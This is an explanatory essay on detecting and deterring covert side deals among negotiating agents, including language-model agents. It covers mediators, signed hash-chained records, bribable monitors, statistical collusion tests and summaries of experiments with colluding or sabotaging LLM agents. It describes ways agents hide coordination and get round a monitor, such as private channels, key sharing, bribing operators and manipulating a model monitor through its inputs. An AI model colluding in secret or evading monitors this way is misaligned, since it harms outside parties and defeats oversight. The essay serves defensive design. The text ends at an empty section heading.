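# Detecting and deterring side deals in multi-agent negotiation

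## Side deals and the central mediator

In a multi-agent negotiation, several parties with their own interests try to reach a joint decision, such as which plan to carry out, how to divide a budget, or what a contract should contain. The parties may be people, firms, or programs built on language models that bargain for whoever deployed them. Sometimes a few of them make a side deal, which economists call a side contract. This is a private agreement about how to vote, what to bid, or how to share the proceeds, made outside the rules and hidden from whoever runs the negotiation, that leaves the other parties worse off. One proposed remedy is to send every proposal through a central mediator, which records it. Ideally, a side deal then shows up as behavior that can't be explained from the record.

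### Protocols and open coalitions

A negotiation's protocol is the set of rules that determine who may propose, to whom, in what order, and how a proposal becomes binding. In the protocol used in *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a paper on bargaining theory, a randomly chosen player starts each round by proposing a motion. Any player may then propose a substitute, which replaces the motion only if everyone who votes on the substitute prefers it. The final vote takes place once nobody has another substitute to propose.

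A coalition is a subset of the agents that coordinates its choices. Most protocols allow coalitions, and under majority rule somebody has to form one or nothing passes. They can be harsh on whoever stays outside. In an example from *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025), Alice, Bob and Carol divide a prize by majority vote. If the talks reach a second round, theory predicts that Bob will take everything with Alice's vote. Carol therefore has nothing to wait for, and Alice can take the whole prize in the first round with Carol's vote. Bob gets nothing, and nobody has broken a rule. (Real people are kinder, or worse at the arithmetic: in the paper's laboratory games the shares became more equal as the bargaining became more complex.)

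An agreement is a side deal because of the route it takes and because its members hide it, not because the outsider gets a bad result. Alice's proposal was not a side deal, since she made it where Bob could hear it.

### Three agents, two options

Suppose agents A, B and C choose between options X and Y by majority vote. X is worth 40 to A, 20 to B and 60 to C. Y is worth 30 to A, 60 to B and nothing to C. If each agent votes for the option it prefers, X wins with votes from A and C. Now suppose B privately pays A 25 to vote for Y.

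| What happens | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X wins, no payments | 40 | 20 | 60 | 120 |
| B secretly pays A 25, Y wins | 55 | 35 | 0 | 90 |
| B bids 40 openly, C pays A just over 30, X wins | just over 70 | 20 | just under 30 | 120 |

A and B each gain 15 from the secret payment. Their joint gain, G, is 30 at any price, since the payment only moves value between them. A gives up 10 by switching from X to Y, so it would accept any price above 10, and B would pay up to 40. This reasoning assumes transferable utility, meaning that coalition members can pay one another, so only their joint gain matters. Without payments, A would lose by voting for Y unless B offered something else, perhaps its own vote on a later question.

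C loses 60. The change in total value is G minus the outsiders' loss, or 30 − 60 = −30, so the deal benefits both of its members but leaves the group as a whole 30 worse off.

Secrecy keeps C from responding. If B had sent the offer through the mediator, C would have seen it and could have made a counteroffer. B can pay at most 40, because that is all B gains from Y. If B offered 40, A would end with 70 by voting for Y. C could then keep A's vote by paying slightly more than 30, which is less than the 60 C would lose if Y won. X would win, and the total would stay at 120.

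The open offer protects total welfare, but it still harms C. C ends with less than half of what it had before the bidding started, and A has learned that it gains when others compete for its vote. *Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers* (Kavner, 2026) proves a general result about total welfare. In its model, agents sign contracts before a vote, each promising payments that depend on which option wins. No outcome below the highest possible total welfare is then stable, because the agents can always rearrange payments so that some gain and none lose.

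Kavner's proof that a stable result exists covers only consensus rules, under which an option wins only if everyone ranks it first. Under majority rule there may be no stable result, as the example of the three agents shows. A and B can together secure 90 by choosing Y, A and C can secure 100 with X, and B and C can secure 80 with X. A division is stable only if each pair gets at least the amount it can secure. These amounts add up to 270 and count each agent twice, so a stable division would need at least 135, but there are only 120 to divide. Some pair can always do better by making a new deal. A mediator that takes open offers under majority rule therefore needs a closing rule, or the bidding may cycle indefinitely.

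The secret deal is hard to enforce because the mediator can't enforce an agreement that is hidden from it. If B pays in advance, A can keep the 25, vote for X anyway and end up with 65 instead of 55. If B promises to pay afterwards, B does better to let Y win and then not pay. For a single vote, the deal therefore needs some other support, such as a third party that holds the payment, an expectation of future dealings, or agents that keep promises even when they would gain by breaking them.

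### When private agreement does no harm

The definition of a side deal depends on route and concealment, so it includes some harmless arrangements. If A and C had privately promised each other to vote for X, the outcome would have been the same and nobody would have lost, so G is zero. Private payments can even raise the total. If X were worth only 20 to C instead of 60, its total value would be 80, and B's payment to A, which moves the group to Y, would raise the total to 90. C would still lose 20. But B could also have won with a public offer, because C would pay no more than 20 to keep A's vote and B could outbid that. In this example, at least, the group loses no value by requiring offers to be public.

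Real negotiators may talk privately for reasons other than collusion. Two parties may want to test a half-formed package before showing it to everyone, or to compare limits they would rather not reveal to the whole table. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) include harm in their definition of collusion, which is a coordinated departure from the rules that gives its members an advantage at others' expense. They list the line between useful cooperation and harmful collusion as an open problem, and warn that heavy sanctions can deter agents from legitimate cooperation. A milder human practice they describe is the use of "probity advisors" on some construction projects. These outsiders sit in on procurement meetings and bid evaluations to check that nobody makes a side deal, but leave the parties free to talk.

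Agents can also act together without an agreement, which is called tacit coordination. For example, A might vote for Y because it has noticed that B always returns favours, without the two exchanging any messages. This can harm C as much as an explicit side deal, but there is no hidden message to find.

### The mediator proposal, step by step

The word "mediator" has several meanings in research on language-model agents. In *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, a mediator plays on behalf of every player who chooses to hand over their move. *ProMediate* (2025) uses the word in a sense closer to the everyday one, for a neutral party that steers a discussion and keeps track of agreements but does not police anyone. Here, the mediator is the central party that all proposals must pass through. It keeps the record, an append-only list of proposals, replies, votes and agreements.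 The monitor is the person, program or model that examines the record for signs of a side deal. The same party may serve as both mediator and monitor.

The proposal makes four claims, each based on the one before: all proposals pass through the mediator, a side deal leaves a mismatch between the record and what the agents do, the monitor can find the deal, and a penalty can deter it. Each step requires an assumption, and some of the assumptions are stronger than they seem.

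The claim that all proposals pass through the mediator can only apply to legitimate proposals, since side deals would otherwise be impossible. A gap in the record can then point to a side deal, provided that the record is complete and accurate and that honest agents don't habitually settle things elsewhere. An operator who runs all the agents can try to close the other channels, but new ones can appear unexpectedly. In one condition of *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), an agent in a competitive game "notices" among its available tools one that opens a private line to another player without the rest knowing. The agent may accept or refuse the tool.

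The mismatch claim assumes that a side deal changes what its members do, and that a monitor can detect the change. A's vote for Y looks odd only to a monitor who knows that A values X at 40 and Y at 30, and negotiators usually keep such figures to themselves. If A has argued for Y from the start, its vote is consistent with its earlier statements.

An experiment with committees shows how little there can be to compare. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, had groups of three to eight language-model agents discuss a case for four rounds and then vote between two options, one of which the evidence supported. A hidden subset had instructions to push the other option and, if it had two or more members, a private channel. In 57% of these attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote. After the vote, a rule that only checked for votes for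 the target distinguished colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly (a score of 0.990, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). But that rule works because the experimenters knew which option was wrong. In the three-agent example, there is no known right answer, and Y is a reasonable choice that B openly favours. The experiment also covered only committee decisions, with no bargaining over terms.

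To find a side deal, the monitor must also tell a suspicious mismatch from an innocent one; B's arguments in open session may have persuaded A, for example. Two quantities describe how well the monitor does: the detection probability p, the chance that a side deal is found and punished, and the false-positive probability q, the chance that agents without a side deal are punished. Mohsin and Rahman built q into their test by including groups that coordinate privately for honest reasons. *Colosseum* (2026) audits collusion in cooperative tasks, such as assigning work within a software team, where the experimenters can compute the best joint result and measure how far each agent's action falls short of it. That measure isn't available in a negotiation among agents with private values.

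Finally, deterrence assumes that agents weigh the expected penalty when they decide, and that the penalized agent will still exist to bear it. The second assumption may well fail for software because, as Idowu and colleagues point out, a developer can replace a sanctioned model with a slightly altered copy that has a clean reputation. The combined fine F needed to outweigh the joint gain depends on G and p, and a later section works it out. No fine can make up for a failure at an earlier step, because if p is zero, the expected fine is zero however large F is. The alternative is to change the rules of the negotiation so that no coalition can gain from a side deal. Such rules are called collusion-proof, and they would leave little need for a monitor.

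### From stakeholder games to a test of the whole chain

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) gives an early sketch of this arrangement for language-model agents. It adapts a classroom exercise in which six parties negotiate over a building project. They negotiate five issues with three to five options each, which makes 720 possible deals. Every party has secret scores for the options and a minimum score it will accept. The party leading the project opens with a proposal, the agents speak in turn for 24 rounds, and the leader proposes the final deal. The deal passes if at least five parties, including the leader and a party with a veto, reach their minimum scores.

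In one variant, an agent was told to sabotage the talks by isolating another party, pushing deals that this party would oppose and others might support. With GPT-4 playing all the roles, agreement fell from 81% of games to 63% when the saboteur picked its own victim, and to 58% when the experimenters named one. The named victim also scored lower in the final deal. Abdelnabi and colleagues found the attack more successful when the saboteur's interests were close to those of the leader and the veto party, and they describe the result as a powerful coalition.

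That result is weaker evidence than it sounds. Each condition had 20 games, so the fall from 81% to 58% comes to about five games. The game's rules may also explain some of the fall. In the ordinary game, a deal can leave one party unsatisfied, as long as it isn't the leader or the veto holder. The saboteur prefers no deal, so when it is present, all five other parties must be satisfied. The experiment also covers only open manipulation. The saboteur acted through public messages, and the parties had no hidden agreement and no way to pay one another.

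Two teams have since rerun the benchmark. In *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, García, Hájková and colleagues (2025) tested whether discussion matters by giving the leader the rules and the descriptions of the parties and having it propose a deal without any conversation. With GPT-4o Mini, this single agent found an acceptable deal in 80% or 90% of games, depending on how often it could revise its reasoning, compared with 80% for six agents in discussion. They also noticed that the parties do not actually vote. The software counts a party as accepting whenever the deal meets its minimum, so the other five parties can influence the outcome only by persuading the leader, and B cannot buy A's vote. The saboteur barely changed how unequally the final deals divided the scores, and García and colleagues suspect that it does not alter the game much.

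The second rerun, by Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, again found that the named victim did worse, but agreement did not fall. With a named victim, it rose from 55% to 70% for GPT-4o mini and stayed at 85% for Qwen2.5-72B, an open model. Two studies have now found harm to the victim, while the harm to the group looks like a feature of one model or of a small sample. The three studies provide little evidence about agents that conspire.

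Abdelnabi and colleagues end the original paper by suggesting future work on private communication, on moderator agents that detect and penalise intruders, and on attackers who deceive the moderator. No published experiment appears to have combined these in a coalition negotiation, with agents free to strike private bargains, a mediator that logs the open ones, a monitor and a fine. The groundwork is also recent. In April 2026, *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) still described the study of how language-model agents form coalitions as "conspicuously absent from the literature". The Cooperative AI Foundation's undated page on research priorities, *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, lists detecting collusion and designing rules that prevent it among the work the foundation would like to fund.

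*Institutional AI* (2026) comes closest to a full test, combining an append-only log, an automatic detector and a component that enforces the rules. It simulates a market in which language-model agents act as firms and decide how much to produce. The detector compares how much they produce with thresholds that the experimenters set in advance from economic theory. Collusion in such a market harms the firms' customers, who are not players in the game, whereas C is a player with a vote and could have defended itself for a little over 30 if it had known of B's offer.

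## What the mediator records and who checks the mediator

An open offer from B would have helped C only if the mediator had passed it on promptly and unchanged. A mediator that handles every message can lose or alter messages, or show different agents different versions of the talks. Cryptography can expose most of this tampering, but it helps much less when the mediator is also the monitor and someone pays it to overlook a side deal.

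### From a signed proposal to an outcome

Suppose B offers A 25 for its vote, this time openly. B writes out the terms and signs them with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with B's matching public key can check that the signature belongs to that exact text. The mediator adds the time and a serial number, appends the proposal to the record, and sends it to A and C, who each sign a receipt. After the vote, the mediator records the outcome with a list of the proposals and votes that led to it. If Y wins, B owes A 25, and anyone can trace the payment back to the recorded offer.

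Because of the signatures, B can't later deny that it offered 25, and the mediator can't invent an offer from B without B's key. A's receipt stops A from denying that the offer arrived, but doesn't commit A to accepting it.

To prevent silent deletion, the mediator links the entries in a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and changing a single character of the text changes the hash. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so if the mediator rewrites entry 3, the hash stored in entry 4 no longer matches. Repairing entry 4 breaks the match in entry 5, and so on to the end of the record, where anyone who kept the latest hash will notice the change.

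A dishonest mediator could still keep two chains, one with B's offer for A to read and one without it for C. Each would pass the check on its own. To guard against this, which engineers call equivocation, the mediator has to send each new hash to independent witnesses, who sign and publish it without needing to read the proposals. If C's copy of the record ends in a different hash from the published one, C knows that somebody else has seen a different record.

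*Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions* (Mih, 2026) describes a similar scheme for two companies whose agents deal with each other without a mediator. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the body that standardizes internet protocols. One agent signs a request that names the recipient, the terms and a time limit. The second agent checks the request against a fixed list of rules, then signs a statement of each rule's result and the action it took. Each agent then signs a receipt for the other's statement. The agents record refusals the same way as acceptances, and a missing rule result is visible, so an agent can't report only the checks that came out well.

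The draft also covers exchanges that break off halfway. Suppose C sends a counteroffer to the mediator, which B has paid, and the mediator holds it back until voting closes. Signatures and hash chains don't help if an entry never gets into the record. But if C can lodge its signed counteroffer directly with a witness, it has dated proof that it tried. Mih treats an unanswered half of an exchange as evidence of the attempt, and distinguishes between unconfirmed delivery, a recipient that let the deadline pass, and a recipient that refused to sign. Only the last two count against the recipient, so C would also want proof of delivery.

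Honest mistakes can do damage too. If A writes "I could live with X if the budget holds" and the mediator records this as "A supports X", A's later vote for Y will look like a betrayal. The record should therefore keep A's own signed words and label any summary as the mediator's. Two programs that write out the same terms in a different order will also compute different hashes, and may each report that the other changed the deal. Mih's draft requires a single standard layout for this reason, but leaves the message formats to a later version.

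### Only recorded agreements take effect

In computer security, complete mediation means that every attempt to use a protected resource has to pass a check. In a negotiation, it means that only recorded agreements can take effect. The mediator counts only the votes it receives, and it releases money or permissions only when a recorded agreement calls for them. A and B can still talk privately, but the mediator won't carry out any deal they make that way.

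*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a strict version of this for a single agent. The agent runs inside a program called the Airlock, which is its only channel to the outside world. To take an action, such as booking a hotel, the agent must submit a formal proof that the action keeps to the contract in every case that the contract's model of the world allows. The Airlock carries out the action only if the proof is correct. It can check a proof easily even if the untrusted agent had to work hard to find it.

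The running example happens to contain a side deal. A family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip for at most 2,000 euros. A model chosen in advance must rate each hotel at least 7 out of 10. The agent tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, but the Airlock rejects the booking because the hotel has no rating. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same 5 because the Airlock keeps the first answer.

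The Airlock does not detect the commission, and Ciliberto and colleagues don't claim that it does. If the Belvedere had scored an 8, the agent could have booked it within the budget and the agency would have kept the commission. The contract only limits how much the side deal can harm the family. In the three-agent vote, a contract could not limit the harm this way without restricting the vote itself, because A is permitted to choose Y. Ciliberto and colleagues develop the system only for one agent under one contract, so it still has to be extended to a group of negotiators.

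Under complete mediation, A and B have to enforce their side deal themselves. An operator that controls all their outside dealings can also stop a third party from holding the payment, but it can't rule out promises that A and B each have a reason to keep.

Such promises can hold if A and B expect to meet again. Suppose A votes first and B pays a price t afterwards. B gains 40 from Y, so it earns 40 − t from each deal it honours, and it saves t if it cheats. Let d be the chance that each vote is followed by another one like it, and suppose A never trusts B again after a broken promise. B can then expect d/(1 − d) further deals, and it does better to pay if

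(40 − t) × d/(1 − d) ≥ t, which simplifies to d ≥ t/40.

At a price of 25, B keeps its promise if the chance of another vote is at least 62.5%. At a price of 12, which is still enough to win A over, a 30% chance is enough. Agents that a company runs against each other every day would easily exceed that threshold, so complete mediation is most effective against side deals among agents that meet only once.

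A could also hand B its signing key. B would then cast A's vote itself, without having to trust A to vote as agreed. The signature would still be valid, since a signature only proves which key produced it. Mih says the whole scheme depends on the link between keys and their owners, and leaves that link to other systems.

### The three-agent vote on the record

If A and B make their deal in secret, the record of the vote might look like this.

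| Entry | From | Content | What a monitor can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | Proposes X | A and B received the proposal |
| 2 | A | "I support X" | A backed X before the vote |
| 3 | B | Proposes Y and gives reasons | A and C received the proposal; B offered nothing in return for votes |
| 4 | B | Votes for Y | B voted for its own proposal |
| 5 | C | Votes for X | C voted for its own proposal |
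| 6 | A | Votes for Y | A changed sides with no recorded concession |
| 7 | Mediator | Y wins by two votes to one, citing entries 1 and 3 to 6 | The result follows from the votes |
| None | B | Pays A 25 | Nothing, because the payment never passed through the mediator |

A monitor can prove that A backed X and then voted for Y, and that nobody openly offered A anything in between. It can't tell whether B made a side deal with A or convinced A with the reasons in entry 3. How suspicious A's switch is depends on how often honest agents change their minds without getting anything in return.

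The cryptography protects only what has been recorded. Because of the signatures and the hash chain, A can't deny entry 2 and the mediator can't remove it to protect A. But if A had kept quiet until the vote, the record would show no change of sides, and every signature would still be valid. ElBendary (2026), in *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening*, argues without a formal proof or a test that, if nobody can tamper with the logs, agents who coordinate outside their sanctioned channels will always leave detectable anomalies in them.

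### Who may read the record

If everyone can read the record as it grows, C can answer an open offer in time, and any agent can check that the mediator has entered its messages correctly. But B can also check that A voted as agreed, which makes it easier to buy votes.

The mediator could show the votes to the monitor alone and announce only the totals. This achieves little with three agents, because B knows its own vote and can guess C's, and so can work out A's from the totals. In a larger group, it makes bribery riskier. If B votes for Y in a group of nine and pays four others to do the same, but Y gets only four votes, at least one of the four has cheated. B can't tell which, and all of them can claim to have been loyal. The drawback is that the other agents have to trust the monitor's reading of a record they can't see.

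A third possibility is to keep everything sealed until the end. Each agent first submits only a hash of its proposal or vote, then reveals the text once everyone has submitted a hash. No agent can then change its choice after seeing another's. A monitor can still examine the full record afterwards and impose a fine. But in the three-agent example, C can't outbid an offer it can't read, so sealing B's open offer would leave C almost as badly placed as the secret deal does.

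In ordinary bargaining, people often use a mediator to keep information from the other side. Copic and Ponsati (2008), in *Robust bilateral trade and mediated bargaining*, study a buyer and a seller who submit bids over time to a mediator, which keeps the bids secret until they are compatible. Say the seller needs at least 60 and the buyer would pay up to 100. If they haggled openly, a seller who came down from 90 to 80 would reveal that it had room to go lower. With the mediator, the buyer learns nothing from that concession until the bids are compatible. Copic and Ponsati describe equilibria in which every pair that can gain from trading eventually trades, including one in which the two sides split the net gain equally. These trades are delayed because the traders hold out for a while before they concede.

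However, hiding concessions doesn't guarantee a compromise. *Mediation*, by Jarque, Ponsati and Sakovics, presents a related model in which only a passive auctioneer sees the concessions. That model always has an equilibrium in which the parties settle only at the most extreme terms. Both models have just two parties, so nobody can form a coalition against a third. When C joins the negotiation, the secrecy that protects A and B from each other also hides their offers from C, the agent that most needs to know about them.

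Monitoring reduces confidentiality even when the contents of log entries are sealed. Mih notes that the log can still reveal who deals with whom and how often, and the draft has no remedy for this yet.

Negotiators also have a strong incentive to bribe a mediator that keeps everyone's secrets. If the buyer in the example learned that the seller would accept 60, it could hold out for a price just above 60 and gain nearly 40, instead of the 20 it would get from an equal split. It would pay the mediator up to 20 for that information. The leak would leave no trace in the record, because the mediator would not have altered or deleted anything.

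### When the mediator has interests of its own

The choice of mediator can affect whether a deal closes, even without bribes. Larsen, Lu and Zhang, in *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, analyzed tens of thousands of negotiations over wholesale used cars, in which employees of a third company relayed offers by phone. High-performing mediators were about 22% more likely to close a deal than low performers, mainly because they helped the two sides agree faster. Some mediators also favor one party. Yamaguchi (2025), in *Bilateral Bargaining with a Biased Intermediary*, models one who shares that party's interests, suggests the price and collects a commission.

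The standard economic model of a bribed monitor comes from *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a working paper published as a journal article in 1986. The model has a principal (such as a factory owner), a worker whose effort the owner can't see, and a supervisor who can learn something about that effort. The supervisor reports to the owner, who pays both of them.

If the owner could see every payment between the worker and the supervisor, the owner could pay the supervisor a fixed wage, which leaves no reason to lie, and base the worker's pay on the supervisor's report. Tirole then lets the worker and the supervisor pay each other in secret. In his example, the worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and the supervisor inspects a sample. The owner would like to pay the worker less when the sample contains many faulty parts. But the worker and the supervisor earn more between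 them if the supervisor always reports few faults, and they can share the difference. The owner then learns nothing from the reports and would do better not to hire a supervisor.

That result depends on the owner having no other information. Tirole points out that if the owner can observe an outcome related to the quality of the parts, the owner can tie the supervisor's pay to it, which gives the supervisor a reason to be strict with the worker. For a factory, the outcome might be customer complaints. It's harder to think of one for a negotiation over private values, where only the agents know how good the result was.

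A monitor in the three-agent vote could be tempted by a bribe, just as the supervisor could. Suppose the monitor can prove the side deal between A and B, and the combined fine F is 60. A and B would pay up to 60 to keep the monitor quiet. If the monitor earns a fixed fee, it loses nothing by taking the money. If it earns a reward R for each side deal it proves, A and B have to offer it at least R, and at R = 60 no bribe leaves all three better off. The operator could pay the reward out of the fine.

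But a monitor that earns 60 for each conviction also has a reason to accuse honest agents. How far it can go depends on whether it reports what economists call hard or soft information. A supervisor can withhold hard information but can't falsify it, whereas it can report anything when the information is soft. *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (Kessler, 2000) found that the possibility of collusion costs the principal nothing extra when a supervisor who monitors a worker's effort reports hard information. This is a good argument for signed records, which make the votes and proposals hard information. The monitor can't invent a vote by A, and the receipts make it risky to leave one out. The conclusion that A's vote was part of a side deal is still soft information, because it depends on an interpretation of the vote that can be disputed.

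A monitor with that much discretion can make threats as well as take bribes. In *Regulatory Mechanism Design with Extortionary Collusion*, Mookherjee and Tsumagari (2022) model a supervisor and an agent, where whichever has more bargaining power can threaten the other with a damaging report. They find that the supervisor is worthless to the principal if the agent has more bargaining power. The agent in their model knows everything the supervisor knows, so it can take all of the supervisor's gains and have the supervisor approve whatever the agent reports. Hiring a supervisor can be worthwhile if the supervisor has more bargaining power, though they prove this only under certain conditions and for a single indivisible good.

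It therefore matters who chooses the monitor. If the three agents pick or dismiss the monitor by majority vote, A and B can threaten to replace it, and C can't protect it. Mookherjee and Tsumagari point to a controlled experiment in India in 2009 and 2010, in which some firms were randomly assigned pollution auditors instead of choosing their own. The assigned auditors reported more pollution, and the experimenters' own measurements confirmed that actual pollution fell. In Italy, a 2011 reform replaced municipal auditors chosen by mayors with randomly assigned ones. Towns then collected more property tax and paid off more debt, especially where the risk of corruption was high.

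Both cases involve human auditors, who have careers and clients. Randomly assigning software monitors helps only if the monitors in the pool are independent of one another, and several copies of one program run by one operator would not be.

*Weak Ex Ante Collusion and Design of Supervisory Institutions* (Mookherjee, Motta and Tsumagari, 2014) presents an earlier, more optimistic model, in which employing a supervisor is always worthwhile even though the supervisor and agent may collude. Neither of them can commit to a threat, and their relative bargaining power makes no difference. The supervisor has only a rough idea of the agent's costs, so the two can't bargain perfectly over a bribe, and the principal can exploit this. The later model seems the better guide for monitors that agents can choose, since the earlier one can't explain why taking that choice away helped in India and Italy.

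In the 2014 model, a principal who lets the supervisor deal with the agent alone does worse than with no supervisor at all. Delegation works if the agent can appeal to the principal. Nobody ever appeals in the model, but the possibility gives the agent a better alternative when it bargains with the supervisor. A negotiation could give C a similar right to bypass the mediator and take its signed receipts to whoever runs the system. The model has no outsider like C whom the other two are cheating, but C would have even more reason than the agent to use such a right.

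A and B might also approach the monitor before there is anything to report. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes paying a supervisor to misreport what it found from paying it to stop looking. It shows that the principal can ignore payments to stop looking if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. A program needs little compute to read a log, but a log of ordinary-looking votes may contain little information. It is also hard to tell a monitor that has stopped looking from one that looked and found nothing, unless someone occasionally plants a fake side deal and checks whether the monitor reports it.

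### Several mediators and attested hardware

The operator can also divide the mediator's job among several parties. Computer scientists have long studied how a group of machines can agree on a single record when some of them may fail or send false or conflicting messages. *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) gives the classical bound that a group needs at least 3f + 1 machines to tolerate f faulty ones. The operator therefore needs at least four mediators to tolerate one corrupt mediator, and at least seven to tolerate two.

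Three mediators are too few if one of them may be corrupt. The corrupt mediator may go silent, so the other two must be able to approve an entry without it, which means any two signatures must be enough. But then the corrupt mediator can sign one version of an entry with one honest mediator and a conflicting version with the other. With four mediators and three signatures required, any two groups of three share at least two members. At least one of those is honest and will refuse to sign both versions.

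Having four mediators keep the record protects it from a corrupt minority only if the mediators fail independently. Four copies of the same model may well misread A's vote in the same way, and if one operator runs all four, B can corrupt them all by bribing that operator. Even four independent mediators can establish only what the agents said and did, which leaves open whether A and B had a deal. Each mediator also learns the agents' secrets, so B could bribe any of the four to learn about A's limits.

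Attested hardware restricts what the mediator's operator can do. A chip measures the running software and signs the result, and the agents compare that measurement with the one for the version they agreed on. Ciliberto and colleagues rely on this for the Airlock, which anyone may host because the parties check the program and don't need to trust the host. An operator who takes B's money can't swap in a version that loses C's counteroffers without the agents noticing, but can still switch the machine off or cut its connection.

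The agents now have to trust the chip's maker and whoever reviewed the software. In the Airlock, a small proof checker makes the decision, and people can inspect it thoroughly. A monitor that has to decide whether A's change of sides was innocent would probably be a language model, which nobody can inspect in the same way. A and B could try to manipulate it through the messages it reads, and the chip would still correctly certify that the agreed program was running.

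## Inferring an unrecorded agreement from the record

An honest monitor with a complete record still has to decide what A's switch from X to Y means. It has to estimate how A would have voted without a side deal, measure how far A's actual vote differs from that estimate, and consider whether an innocent cause explains the difference equally well.

### Weighing A's vote

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen et al., 2026) treats this as a problem in statistical testing. The null hypothesis is that nobody colluded, and the alternative is that two or more agents did. If the monitor knew exactly how likely A's behavior was under each hypothesis, it could divide the probability under collusion by the probability under no collusion and flag A when the ratio is high enough. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no other test catches more collusion at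 the same rate of false alarms.

Suppose that 90% of agents with the kind of side deal A is suspected of would switch to Y, and that 10% of honest agents who had backed X would also switch without a recorded concession. A's switch is then nine times as likely with a side deal as without one. If one session in 20 contains a side deal, the odds before the vote are 1 to 19. The switch raises them to 9 to 19, or a 32% chance, so A is still about twice as likely to be honest as to have a side deal.

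The result depends heavily on the 10% figure, which changes with the circumstances. If B's argument was good enough to win over 30% of honest agents, the ratio falls to three and the chance of a side deal to 14%. A's preferences may also have changed. If a new cost estimate during the talks raised A's value for Y from 30 to 45, A would switch without any help from B. Or A may have preferred Y from the start and backed X in public in the hope that B would openly offer something for its vote, a bluff that most protocols allow. A may also have made a mistake, such as misreading a ballot that lists Y before X.

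The monitor can separate some of these causes by looking for their other effects. An agent that misread the ballot will probably correct itself if the mediator asks it to confirm its vote before the result becomes binding. An agent whose preferences changed should keep favoring options like Y, while one that sold a single vote should go back to voting as it did before. The monitor needs several sessions to see this difference. Persuasion is the hardest cause to rule out, because B has an incentive to supply a good argument as cover for a bribe.

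### What economists look for in bids

Economists have worked on the same problem in procurement auctions, where firms bid for a contract and the lowest bid wins. A cartel chooses the winner in advance, and its other members submit higher bids to make the auction look competitive.

Porter and Zona (1993), in *Detection of Bid Rigging in Procurement Auctions*, studied highway contracts on Long Island. They reasoned that an honest losing bid still reflects the firm's costs, so a firm with idle equipment bids lower than a busy one even on jobs it loses. A bid for show only has to be higher than the chosen winner's. They found that the ranking of the competitive firms' bids followed measures of cost, while the ranking of the suspected cartel's losing bids did not. They already knew whom to suspect, because court proceedings had pointed to likely members.

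*Deciding between Competition and Collusion* (Bajari and Ye, 2003) proposes two tests that don't need a list of suspects. The first is conditional independence. The analyst predicts each firm's bid from public information about its costs, such as its distance from the site, and measures how far the actual bid deviates from the prediction. Knowing that firm A bid 6% above its prediction on a job should not help the analyst guess whether firm B also bid above its own. If the two firms' deviations rise and fall together over many jobs, something other than the public cost information connects their bids.

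The other test is exchangeability, which means that a firm should respond to each rival's costs in the same way. Suppose firm A cuts its price when C has a depot next to the site, but not when B does. A seems to treat C, but not B, as a competitor.

A firm can fail either test without colluding. If A and B buy asphalt from the same supplier and the analyst doesn't know it, a rise in that supplier's price will push both bids above the prediction. The tests compare the bids with the analyst's model of costs, so an omission from the model can produce the same result as collusion.

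A monitor could apply exchangeability to votes. Suppose it has records of 40 votes before which A had announced support for the other side's option, 20 on proposals by B and 20 on proposals by C. A switched to B's proposal 12 times and to C's twice. If A were equally willing to switch to either, a split at least this lopsided in B's favor would occur about once in 900 times. So chance is a poor explanation, but B may simply make better proposals. The monitor also needed 40 votes to find this pattern, because a vote carries much less information than a price.

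Testing every pair of agents for a side deal can also flag honest pairs by chance. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so a monitor that tests each pair at the usual 5% significance level should expect to flag about two even if all are honest.

### Regret and coalition advantage

An auction analyst has to estimate the firms' costs. *Colosseum* avoids that problem by using cooperative tasks in which the experimenters set every agent's rewards. Language-model agents divide software tickets among themselves, schedule hospital patients and supplies, or arrange meetings. In the ticket task, the agents talk first, then each claims at most one ticket. The group's score rises with the number and priority of the claimed tickets, and falls with every duplicate claim and with the cost of the work, which differs between agents.

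An agent's regret is the reward it missed by not choosing its best action, given what everyone else did. If rᵢ is agent i's reward, xᵢ its action and x₋ᵢ the actions of all the others, then

regret of i = (the highest rᵢ(x′, x₋ᵢ) over all actions x′ open to i) − rᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ)

coalition advantage = average regret of the outsiders − average regret of the coalition's members

If the members missed 2 points each on average and the outsiders missed 5, the coalition advantage is 3. A positive figure means the members came closer to their best possible results than the outsiders did to theirs.

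This measure would miss the side deal between A and B. Based only on the values of X and Y, A could have gotten 40 instead of 30 by voting for X, so its regret is 10. B's regret is zero because it got the option it wanted. C's regret is also zero, since Y would have won however C voted. The coalition advantage is therefore 0 − 5 = −5, as if the coalition had done worse than the outsider, although C lost 60. If B pays only after A has voted for Y, including the payment removes A's regret but raises the advantage only to zero. The measure still leaves out C's loss, because regret counts only what an agent could have gained by acting differently.

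*Colosseum* also measures the whole group's regret, which is how far its total falls short of the best possible. The deal raises regret by 30, because Y is worth 90 in total and X is worth 120, but A voting for Y by mistake would have raised it by the same amount. A coalition can also gain without lowering the total much. In the hospital task, some coalitions included the agent that controls shared supplies and were told to benefit themselves without hurting the overall result. The group's regret stayed about the same as with no collusion.

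### Nineteen models with a private channel

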